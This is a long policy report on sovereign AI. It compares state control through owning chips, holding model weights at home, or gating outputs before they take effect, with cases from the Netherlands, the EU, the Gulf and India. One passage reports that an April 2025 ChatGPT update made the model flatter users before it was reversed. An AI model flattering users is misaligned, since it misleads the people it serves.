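# Controlling AI at the Point of Release, Compared with Owning the Chips or Holding the Weights

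## Where a state can control AI: chips, weights or release

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to use and govern AI without another state or a foreign company being able to overrule it. The phrase spread after November 2023, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Paris conference that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*). A year later, *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) described two main strategies among governments. Some paid for national models. Taiwan, for example, spent $7.4 million adapting Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, to Taiwanese government and media data. Others bought computing power. France put about $44 million into new AI chips for a state-owned supercomputer near Paris. A state can also leave the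 machines and models in foreign hands and try to control what comes out of them.

Writers define AI sovereignty differently. Chavez described a policy of putting models, infrastructure and data in the hands of domestic actors. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines it as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, across eight layers that include energy, computing and education. *Sovereign AI* (2025) uses four layers (data, compute, models and norms) and writes sovereignty as a function of them, S = f(D, C, M, N). In practice, the formula means that sovereignty comes in degrees, and that a country short of data or computing will struggle to control its models however much it spends on them. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes AI sovereignty from some older, related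 terms. Data sovereignty concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, cloud sovereignty concerns where a cloud is located and who can access it, and digital sovereignty covers national control over information systems in general.

Analysts still disagree about how much independence "AI sovereignty" implies. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) separates "harder" notions, in which every component is domestic, from "softer" ones, in which a government keeps some strategic control over its dependencies. Few countries can afford the hard version. The soft version may lead to "a false sense of security", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), because vendors keep their leverage. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country can control the whole chain from minerals to applications.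 It recommends "managed interdependence", meaning alliances, several suppliers and technical standards that make switching easier. Belli also reports a harsher view, that sovereignty is an illusion and states should aim for resilience to shocks.

### The basic terms, and two senses of "release"

Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference. Because weights are stored as a file, anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without asking the company that trained it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are closed. The *International AI Safety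 Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones.

Model release is the decision to let people outside the developer use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid API access for programmers, to weights, data and code that anyone can download and use without restriction. A developer can withdraw a chatbot, but nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them.

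Output release is the moment a model's answer or action leaves the system and takes effect. It happens every time somebody uses the model, perhaps thousands of times a day in one office. Different people, under different laws, can control model release and output release. For example, a company in California may release a model publicly, and an official in Europe may refuse to release a letter that the model drafted.

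### One request, from file to letter

Suppose a tax office uses an AI agent, a program that lets a model use files and tools to work through a task in several steps. A small firm has claimed back value-added tax (VAT) on a van. The agent finds the claim in the office's database, copies the relevant pages and sends them, with instructions, to a foreign company's model. Chips in a data centre abroad hold the model's weights, perform the inference and send back a draft decision that refuses part of the refund. The agent then enters the new amount in the ledger and posts the decision to the firm. The firm is now missing part of the refund it claimed and has to appeal if it disagrees.

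Four kinds of control bear on this request, at different points.

| Control | When it acts | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | Before the tax office can send anything | Decide whether the office may use the model at all |
| Chips | During inference | Stop or ration the machines, and possibly read what passes through them |
| Weights | During inference | Run the model somewhere else, alter it, or keep an old version going |
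| Output release | After the model answers, before the letter or ledger entry takes effect | Hold the output, refuse it, or send it to a human official |

Two parties can control the model's release here. The developer (or its government) can refuse to offer the model to foreigners, and the tax office's own state can forbid it at home.

An output gate, a checkpoint that holds each output until an authority's conditions are met, acts too late to protect the taxpayer's file, which has already gone abroad by the time the draft comes back. Some buyers address this by contract. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an attempt to build fully open and sovereign AI search, cites advice from the software company Palantir to insist on "zero data retention", under which the model's provider keeps nothing after answering. This is weaker protection than never sending the file, because it depends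 on the provider keeping its promise.

### Continuity, authority and restraint

A government that asks for sovereign AI may want any of three things. Continuity means nobody can cut off the country's access to AI. Authority means nothing takes effect on the country's territory without the government's permission. Restraint means that dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, do not spread.

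Tanner and colleagues give a different list of what states say they want: critical systems that are secure and keep running, economic value, models that fit local language and law, and influence over international rules. This list clearly includes continuity, and the point about local law is partly about authority. Jobs and language are also real motives, but they do not determine who can overrule whom. Restraint comes mostly from the separate literature on AI safety, which may be why debates about sovereignty so often leave it out. Stanford HAI warns that a policy serving one sovereignty goal may undermine another, as the tax office example shows.

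If the office downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, continuity improves a great deal, because the office keeps the model even if the developer stops publishing new ones. Authority does not change, because an agent can send a wrong letter as easily from the office's own server as from one abroad. The strategy is awkward for restraint, because it depends on somebody publishing weights that anyone can download, including people who will remove the safeguards.

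If the office keeps the foreign model and requires an official to approve every letter and ledger entry, that serves authority. But if the foreign company withdraws the model, the staff go back to doing refunds by hand. The official's approval also doesn't stop a criminal in another country from using the same model to write malware.

A government that keeps a dangerous model from foreign users may be exercising restraint, but it also interrupts service for any foreign office that relies on the model. This risk became real in June 2026, when the United States cut off foreign access to two leading models.

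### Servers in Apeldoorn

A Dutch case from 2026 shows that owning the building can give a state little control. The case concerns tax software, not an AI model, but the legal position would be much the same for a model.

The Dutch tax office collects about €80 billion a year in VAT, using a system roughly forty years old. In March 2025 it awarded the contract to replace that system to an American firm, Fast Enterprises. The servers would be on the tax office's own site in Apeldoorn, without using the cloud, but Fast would run both the software and the machines. Critics feared that the US government could access taxpayers' data or press the company to switch the system off, according to DutchNews' *Tax office delays new VAT system to take control from US firms* (2026).

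In a letter to parliament of 17 March 2026, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior finance minister Eelco Eerenberg, accepted that the worry about data had a basis. He wrote that because Fast falls under American jurisdiction, the data are potentially within reach of the CLOUD Act and the FISA Amendments Act, which allows collection for national security without an individual court order. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, which contains the CLOUD Act's provision, a provider of communication or remote computing services must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. A state's legal power over data can therefore depend on which company controls them as well as where they are stored. The customer's own law still applies, and the U.S. Department of Justice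 notes that providers and the data they control may be subject to more than one country's laws, which leaves a company answering to two governments at once.

Disclosure and switching off are separate powers, and the CLOUD Act provision concerns only disclosure. In Apeldoorn, however, both risks arose because the supplier's staff ran the machines. Eerenberg's officials first planned to supervise the supplier on site, asked for staff outside American jurisdiction, and discussed moving the contract to a separate European entity. On 11 June the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) told parliament that a risk analysis had found such measures insufficient "in the current geopolitical context" (in translation). The tax office would instead run the servers itself and control the channel for software updates, and Fast would lose direct access to live data. An independent Dutch party now holds a copy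 of the source code and must release it if the supplier drops out or if a foreign law creates a risk of forced access. The change forced the office to give up its July 2026 launch date for VAT refunds. Cancelling the contract would have cost some €200 million, according to DutchNews.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe, decide and act on the running system. The tax office had the site from the beginning but lacked operational control. Stanford HAI lists three readings of "compute sovereignty": the territory where the data centre stands, the nationality of the firm that owns it, and the nationality of the chip supplier. None of these covers who runs the machines day to day, which was the deciding issue in Apeldoorn.

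Even under the repaired arrangement, the office still uses an IBM mainframe and depends on non-European suppliers for security updates and licence checks. Eerenberg called full autonomy unrealistic, though he added that these systems would not stop at once if a supplier withdrew. He also wants his staff to use AI to write software faster, but the more advanced models come from outside Europe, and congestion on the electricity grid prevents the office from expanding its own data centre. A copy of source code is also easier to get than its AI equivalent, a copy of the weights, because the developer of a closed model sells access to the weights but does not hand them over.

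Other governments weigh the same risks differently. Finland's tax administration runs the same package on its own machines and will soon move it to an American company's cloud. Eerenberg said Finland was doing this for resilience. Both losing a building and losing a supplier threaten continuity, but the Finns presumably worry more about losing a building.

### Sovereignty as a product

Companies now sell products to meet this demand. Nvidia sells complete data centres under the name "AI factories", and Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships in June 2026. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell "sovereign" clouds with different degrees of separation from the American provider. In the weakest version, the American company runs everything, and the customer gets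 local storage and added technical controls, sometimes including its own encryption keys. In a stronger version, a local firm operates the American technology to put the data beyond American legal demands, as the French company S3NS does with Google's. The strongest version runs disconnected from the American company's global network.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A country that buys Nvidia's whole package owns its machines, but would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to a rival's chips. OpenAI's partners get a model adapted to their language but cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that American law still applies to them. Their overall conclusion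 deserves some weight because it is unfavourable to Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all given Stanford HAI money. Stanford HAI's advice to accept some dependence and choose it carefully suits those companies better. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) is more critical and warns that private providers may end up defining sovereignty on their own terms.

Such a product can help the tax office by keeping the file in the country and letting a local operator keep the service running through a dispute. But none of the products described here requires an official to check the draft before it goes to the taxpayer.

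### Who wants which control

Owning chips appeals most to governments with money or industrial ambitions. France, Canada, Japan and the EU were all investing in public computing when Chavez surveyed the field, and *Sovereign AI* counts the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as state-led cases. They are far behind the United States and China, which together control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*.

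Holding weights at home appeals to states that want models in their own languages, such as Singapore and Taiwan, and to advocates of open-source software. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open models as a way to reduce dependence. *Project Greenhouse* argues that weights alone leave a user dependent on whoever chose the training data and wrote the code.

The main supporters of control over model release are people who worry about dangerous capabilities, though not all of them want closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Control over output release has the fewest supporters so far. They would let machines anywhere do the computing (the "compute plane") and have a separately governed local system (the "authority plane") decide which outputs take effect.

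These camps disagree about facts as well as priorities. They disagree about whether the chip supplier, the cloud operator, the model's developer or the government behind them could actually cut off a tax office's AI, and how fast. They also disagree about how much worse a domestically run model can be before secure access to it no longer makes up for the difference. Another dispute is whether a release gate can stop harms that occur before any output reaches it, including harms from a developer's own use of a model it has never released. Chips can be smuggled, weights can be stolen, and an official with four hundred letters to approve may stop reading them, so the camps also dispute which control fails most easily. Finally, they disagree about whether states that adopt the same control can check that the others are keeping to it.

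## The case for owning the chips and data centres

The first argument for owning compute is that it is physical. A copy of a large model fits on a few hard drives, but the chips that run it for a whole government fill rooms and need their own power supply and cooling. A state can find a data centre within its borders, inspect it, and tax its land and electricity. In an emergency, it can ration or seize the machines. It has none of these powers over a data centre abroad.

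Compute is also scarce. Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* cites an Oxford Internet Institute finding that only 34 countries have public AI compute, and that 24 of them have enough to train models. Supporters of ownership expect a foreign supplier that runs short to serve its own country and its biggest customers first. They add that the other strategies also need compute, because downloaded weights can't run without chips and an official who reviews a model's outputs before release has nothing to review if the data centre stops running the model. W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, calling access to large-scale computing "a strategic necessity".

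Many governments act as if they agree. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries. Of those launched in the first half of 2026, 80 per cent were for infrastructure. But government backing does not always mean government ownership or control. The EU plans to buy hours on machines that private consortia will own, India subsidises hours on private machines, and American companies run much of the equipment in the Gulf.

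### Europe's gigafactories

The EU buys supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body with the participating countries. The largest is JUPITER, in Germany, which ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC is also setting up 19 "AI factories", which give small companies and startups free support. The French machine Alice Recoque arrives only in 2027, although EuroHPC JU's July press release, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), lists it among the systems "already deployed".

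The gigafactories do not exist yet, but they would be much larger. EuroHPC wants up to seven, and EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets their minimum size in "H100-equivalents". The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is only the unit of measure, since the builders are supposed to install the newest chips available. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
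|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing, full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium ones to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The winners have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so the first gigafactory may not open until the second half of 2028.

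Most of the money is also still to come. The programme is advertised at €30 billion, but the EU has committed roughly €1 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, and EuroHPC hopes for more than €20 billion from private investors. The estimated investment is €4–5 billion or more per site. If €5 billion buys a large site of 100,000 chips, each chip costs about €50,000, including its share of the building, cabling and cooling. At that rate, the first phase of a medium site would cost about €1.25 billion, and the €200 million from the EU and its matching partners would cover about a sixth of it.

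This public money buys computing time, spread over five years. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that EU law would have let EuroHPC pay part of the construction cost directly, but EuroHPC chose to act as a guaranteed customer. The consortium finances and owns the site and sells the rest of the capacity. EuroHPC can request priority access to a large block of chips, for example to train a big model, but the consortium only has to provide it on a "best-efforts basis". A European government could still pass an emergency law and requisition the machines, but its ordinary rights are those of a large customer.

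The problem with the Dutch tax servers in Apeldoorn was who ran the site, and the tender gives the public side more control over this. Europeans must control the company that leads each consortium. Qualified staff of that company, or of the site's European host, must do the critical technical work inside the EU. A public board must approve changes of ownership and any foreign access agreement that raises security concerns.

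However, EuroHPC JU exempts large customers from the sovereignty conditions, explicitly including "hyperscalers" (the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google). These customers may run their share of the machines in their own way, though the screening of end users still applies to them. Open Future expects hyperscalers to be among the few customers large enough to make a gigafactory profitable, so a programme meant to reduce dependence on them may need their business. In that case, part of a European gigafactory would work much like an American cloud region in a building rented from a European owner.

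The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would use procurement to push in the same direction. The Commission proposed it on 3 June with the aim of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also make member states assess how exposed their critical public services are to foreign control, and sort cloud services into four levels. The top level, which allows no foreign interference anywhere in the supply chain, would in effect require European hardware and software, but it covers only about 1 per cent of the public procurement market, according to Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

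The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues instead that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats reliance on foreign providers as an information-security risk.

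### The Gulf campuses

The Gulf states have more money to spend and fewer parties to consult. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the think tank CNAS, finds that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed sovereign AI investment. That total includes announced investment as well as money already spent, so it is a poor guide to what is running.

One Emirati system in operation is Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The index lists its budget as $3.54 billion, or nearly $900,000 a chip, so the money must cover much more than chips. That figure equals the 13 billion dirhams the emirate set aside for its whole digital strategy. The government sponsors the system. G42, an Emirati state-owned technology group, supplies the underlying infrastructure, and the American company Oracle operates the cloud.

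Stargate UAE is far bigger and follows a similar pattern. G42 is building it in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In May 2025 the partners announced one gigawatt of capacity, nearly seven times the minimum for a large European gigafactory, and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The surrounding campus is supposed to reach five gigawatts eventually. Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its first announced order from Nvidia was for 18,000 chips, as part of a plan for up to 500 megawatts over five years.

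These campuses give the two states land, buildings and a share of the revenue, but it is less clear whether the states also get a say over the AI that runs there. The operators of Stargate UAE are the companies that a sovereign AI policy is supposed to guard against, and they will serve customers well outside the Emirates. Although the government could cut the site's power, it could not easily run the site without OpenAI and Oracle.

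### India's pool, and a supercomputer from Abu Dhabi

India has spent much less and spread the money more widely. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 10,400 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years, for computing and much else. By early 2026, the shared pool had more than 38,000 chips, according to government figures, and startups, universities and public bodies could rent them for around 65 rupees an hour, less than one US dollar. In February 2026, ministers promised another 20,000.

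Private Indian data-centre companies own these chips, and the state pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill. This is cheap for the government and avoids leaving it with outdated machines, but it also means the government mainly controls the subsidy. If a foreign customer offered the companies a better price, the government would have to outbid that customer, hold the companies to their contracts or use its legal powers.

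The same February, on the sidelines of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Abu Dhabi offered India a national supercomputer. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42, Mohamed Bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras partner* (2026) gives its capacity as 8 exaflops, or eight billion billion calculations a second. Cerebras, one of the partners, is an American company that makes chips the size of a dinner plate. The Indian partner is the state-run Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC).

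G42 and the Indian government settled the commercial terms for Condor Galaxy India in May, during Narendra Modi's state visit to Abu Dhabi, but the machine was not yet running. It will consist of 64 Cerebras systems and may be the largest AI cluster in India, according to Middle East AI News' *G42, India finalise commercial framework for Condor Galaxy*. Nvidia rates an H100 at about one petaflop (a thousandth of an exaflop) for common AI arithmetic. If Nvidia and Cerebras count in the same way, Condor Galaxy India will equal about 8,000 H100s, a third of JUPITER.

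Joshi (2026) writes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that the project combines Emirati capital, American chips, and expertise from both the UAE and the United States. India's rules govern the machine, including the requirement to store data locally. G42 will install, operate and maintain it with C-DAC, according to GDN Online, and researchers from both countries will use it for work on health, energy and mapping.

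Three governments have some control over one machine. India has the strongest legal claim because the machine is on its territory and subject to its data rules. It can forbid a use and, if necessary, send the police. The UAE paid for the machine, and its staff will help run it. The United States has jurisdiction over Cerebras, which makes the spare parts and writes the software that turns a model into instructions for these unusual chips.

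This arrangement probably suits everyone in ordinary times. If India and the UAE fell out, India's ability to keep the system running would depend heavily on how many C-DAC engineers could operate it without G42. If India fell out with Washington, Indian data rules would keep the data in India but would not help it get replacement parts.

### What the owner still depends on

The first edition of CNAS's index, in April 2026, found that Nvidia supplied the chips for 52 per cent of the infrastructure projects it tracked. The August update puts the share at 45 per cent. The drop is weak evidence that governments are relying less on Nvidia. The figure counts projects, so a university's server room counts as much as a gigawatt campus, and some projects do not name a chip supplier. The true share could therefore be higher.

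Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC also makes nearly all other advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia's rivals AMD and Cerebras, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. A government that switches from Nvidia to AMD therefore still depends on TSMC. Europe does not expect to make its own AI chips soon. EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European chips in the gigafactories' second phase, if they are good enough by then. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

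Some buyers also need the US government's permission to get the chips. The United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips going to the UAE and Saudi Arabia since October 2023, partly out of fear that they would end up in China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. That is a small part of what a one-gigawatt campus would hold, so the Gulf states will need further approvals. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, so a Gulf state can own its chips and still have to report to the US government on how it protects them. The UAE had also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

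Owners are also tied to Nvidia because they would have to rewrite code to run it on a rival's chips. EuroHPC asks each gigafactory for a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software, but not until the fourth year after opening.

Chips also break. When Meta trained one of its Llama models on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, every hundred chips would have about nine such faults a year. Many faulty chips work again after a restart, and training strains the hardware more than ordinary use does. Still, a data centre without spare parts would have fewer working chips each year.

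### What it would cost to serve 100,000 officials

None of these programmes shows what a government would pay to run AI only for its own staff, but the gigafactory figures allow a rough estimate.

If a quarter of a government's 100,000 officials each have an AI agent at work at the busiest moment, and each agent produces 20 tokens a second, the government needs 500,000 tokens a second. (A token is a piece of a word, and 20 of them make about 15 words.) If one H100-equivalent produces 500 tokens a second when it runs a large open-weight model for many users at once, which is a fairly cautious assumption, the government needs 1,000 chips.

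At €50,000 each, those chips cost €50 million. Over a five-year life that is €10 million a year, or €100 for each official. The chips would draw about 1.6 megawatts, based on the power EuroHPC requires per chip. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip than a gigafactory does, and EuroHPC calls its estimate a minimum.

Renting an H100 cost very roughly €2.50 an hour in 2025. Renting 1,000 of them around the clock for five years would cost about €110 million, more than twice the price of owning them. But if officials need the chips only during working hours, and the government rents them for ten hours a day on 250 days a year, renting costs about €31 million and owning costs €19 million more. Renting and owning cost the same if the chips are used for 4,000 hours a year, or about eleven hours every day.

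The extra €19 million works out at less than €40 a year per official. Supporters of ownership can reasonably call this a modest insurance premium for a tax office that would otherwise have to process refunds by hand. The premium disappears if rents rise to €4 an hour, because renting in office hours then costs the same as owning. That price is plausible, since CNAS describes chip production in 2026 as a binding constraint on building new data centres.

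Heavier use raises both bills together, so it hardly affects the comparison. But if every official kept several agents running day and night, owning would be much cheaper.

By this estimate, little of this argument requires a gigafactory, because a medium site at full size could serve the staff of 75 such governments. The main reason to build on that scale is to train very large models or sell computing to industry, and both are riskier investments than serving officials. Open Future makes the related point that the EU is betting on future demand for this kind of computing.

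### Drone strikes in March 2026

The qualities that let a state seize a data centre also let an enemy bomb it. This risk was mostly theoretical until the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran attacked targets across the Gulf. Within days Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Amazon's cloud services in the region failed or slowed down, and the company advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

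The strikes show that keeping data centres at home is a risk for a country close to a war. They hit an American company's commercial data centres, so they are not evidence that state ownership attracts drones. Customers of a global cloud company could follow Amazon's advice and restart in Europe, but a ministry could not if it had only one data centre of its own or if the law barred it from sending data abroad. The Finnish tax administration moved in the opposite direction from the Dutch because of this risk, and its reasoning looks stronger after March 2026.

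Owners can respond by building a second site far from the first. For the government with 100,000 officials, a second site able to carry the full load would cost another €50 million, and the insurance premium would no longer look small. The EU's EuroHPC rules require every full-size project to have at least one site with 75,000 chips, which concentrates equipment in one place, but they also allow smaller linked sites that serve as a "strategic backup".

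### Time and bargaining power

Few supporters of ownership now claim that it makes a country independent. Joshi, like Tanner and colleagues, considers independence unrealistic for most nations. Supporters now make the more modest claim that owning part of the chain gives a government time and something to bargain with.

The argument that owning chips gives a government time is convincing. A cloud company can close an account within hours, but under a chip embargo, installed chips keep working and only new deliveries stop. At the fault rate in Meta's training run, a cluster with no spare parts would still have about three-quarters of its chips after three years, even if every fault permanently disabled a chip. The government could use those years to find another supplier or settle the dispute. This only works if its own staff can run the machines. Where Oracle or OpenAI operates the site,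 the foreign company can leave long before the chips wear out. The tender's rules on personnel may therefore matter more than its rules on ownership.

The evidence on bargaining power is more mixed. The UAE obtained chips that Washington had been reluctant to sell, and its money and electricity helped. Europe has some bargaining power through ASML. CNAS advises the US government to make access to American technology more predictable, because no country will accept full dependence on it. The owners hope for this kind of concession, but so far it is a think tank's advice and not American policy.

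Small buyers have much less to offer. Ten countries account for about 90 per cent of disclosed sovereign AI investment, and other countries' totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. The University of Cape Town's new computing centre for African researchers has a grant of about $4.2 million for infrastructure. The centre will be useful to the researchers, but losing its order would make little difference to Nvidia. Countries with small budgets might do better to buy together, as the EU's members are trying to do.

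The owner of a data centre also needs a model to run. When the United States cut off foreign access to two leading models in June 2026, a ministry abroad with its own data centre could not have kept using them, because the developer held the weights.

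## The case for running models whose weights are held at home

A ministry that already had a model's weights on its own machines could have kept using it through the June 2026 suspension. Neither the developer nor its government can delete a copy in somebody else's data centre or start charging more for it. Many open-weight models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users irrevocable permission to run, change and redistribute them free of charge.

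A copy also stays the same until its holder changes it. Developers of hosted models update them without asking customers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that it had begun to flatter users, and reversed the update within days. Developers sell programmers access to fixed, dated versions, but usually retire them after a year or two. A firm may appeal against a tax decision after the version used to make it has been retired. An office that still has the weights can rerun the original request and check whether the model would have refused the refund to a firm with a different name or address.

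The taxpayer's file also stays in the country. Finally, whoever has the weights can train them further, for instance on national tax law and the office's past decisions. Some closed developers offer a limited version of this, but the customer must upload the training files to the developer. Local training matters most for languages that few companies care about. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

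### Four arrangements

A government can have a model at home in four ways, which leave different things in foreign hands.

| Arrangement | What the state has | What stays in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained at home | The weights, the training data, and staff who can repeat the training | Usually the chips |
| Foreign open-weight model run locally | A complete copy of the weights | The training data and methods, and the decision to publish a successor |
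| Adapted foreign model | A copy altered with local data | The same, apart from the local training |
| Closed foreign model in a sealed local data centre | A service that needs no outside connection | The right to copy or alter the weights, the licence, repairs and updates |

Google has sold its Gemini models for sealed data centres since August 2025, and government agencies in Singapore were among the first customers. The hardware can keep the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them, so the customer has the weights on site but cannot copy them. Such a system protects the taxpayer's file as well as a downloaded model does, and the model is usually better. How long the system would keep working in a dispute depends on the contract and on how often the software needs a new licence key.

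Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that a country could help a frontier company build secure data centres on its territory in return for guaranteed access. Forethought adds that the company would gain bargaining power against the US government. The guarantee would still come from a company that must obey American law, so it is worth less than a copy of the weights.

An organization that downloads a model still needs people to run it. The analyst firm theCUBE Research gives open weights eight out of ten for operational control, but warns that a customer who hands the work to a "sovereign managed service" gives up some of that control. The Dutch tax office had the same problem with ordinary software in Apeldoorn.

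### National models and what they are built on

Developers describe many models as sovereign or national, but some of these were built from another country's weights. The table gives each model's size as its number of parameters (weights).

| Model | Country | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | France | 675 billion | From scratch |
| Apertus (2025) | Switzerland | 70 billion | From scratch |
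| PLLuM (2025) | Poland | Up to 70 billion | Mistral and Llama weights |
| Falcon-H1 (2025) | UAE | Up to 34 billion | From scratch |
| K2 Think (2025) | UAE | 32 billion | Qwen2.5, from China's Alibaba |
| K2 Think V2 (2026) | UAE | 70 billion | K2-V2, an Emirati model trained from scratch |
| Sarvam-M (2025) | India | 24 billion | Mistral Small |
| Sarvam 105B (2026) | India | 105 billion | From scratch |
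| Param2 (2026) | India | 17 billion | From scratch |
| Evon v3.3 (2026) | India | 32 billion | Nemotron 3 Nano, from Nvidia |

Most of these models carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Falcon's developer uses its own licence, which adds an acceptable use policy. Meta's licence for Llama 4 excludes companies based in the EU, although anyone there can find the file.

The French company Mistral is the main European supplier. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built wholly or partly on its weights, including PLLuM and projects in Denmark and Bulgaria. Mistral gives these countries a supplier under EU law in place of an American or Chinese one. But it is a private company, and it has not released the weights of some of its other models.

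Apertus is more fully public. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on a public machine and released the data and code along with the weights, so another country could in principle repeat the work. The EU has funded a similar project, EuroLLM, a smaller family of models that covers all 24 official EU languages and was also trained from scratch on a EuroHPC supercomputer.

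The UAE and India have both moved from foreign weights towards their own. K2 Think, from Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42, was built on a Chinese base model, but its successor four months later used an Emirati one. The Bangalore startup Sarvam moved from a French base model to its own in nine months, using chips from the government's subsidised pool. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, trained Param2 for India's 22 official languages. A country that trains its own weights from scratch may still rely on foreign computing. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained an earlier Falcon model, with 180 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud.

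Test results for these models come mostly from their developers. Apertus averaged 67.5 per cent on a set of general language tests, against 67.3 for a Llama model of the same size that was 14 months older. Sarvam reported that its 105-billion-parameter model performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had published six months earlier. Falcon-H1's developers said it matched foreign models twice its size. Mistral Large 3 debuted sixth among open-weight models in a popular ranking based on users' votes.

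K2 Think's developers claimed that it rivalled much larger models in mathematics, but researchers at ETH Zurich objected that its training data overlapped with the test problems. Together, these results suggest that a good national model is six months to a year or so behind foreign open-weight models, which are behind closed ones. Part of the gap is due to money, and accepting it may still be worthwhile for a language with few speakers.

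### Adapting an Nvidia model to Indian languages

In October 2026, the Indian company Gnani.AI published an unusually detailed account of adapting a foreign model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) describes how the company turned Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano into Evon v3.3, a model for English and eight Indian languages. Nvidia had already trained its model on about 25 trillion tokens, and Gnani added 1.27 trillion, roughly 5 per cent of the total.

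Raj and colleagues started with the vocabulary, because Nvidia's tokens split words in Indian scripts into many small pieces. They added 32,000 new tokens, which cut the average from 3.5 tokens a word to 2.2. Since users pay for computing by the token, a letter written in Gujarati or Tamil became about 40 per cent cheaper to process. They then trained the new tokens separately, continued the general training on Indian and English text, and taught the model to follow instructions.

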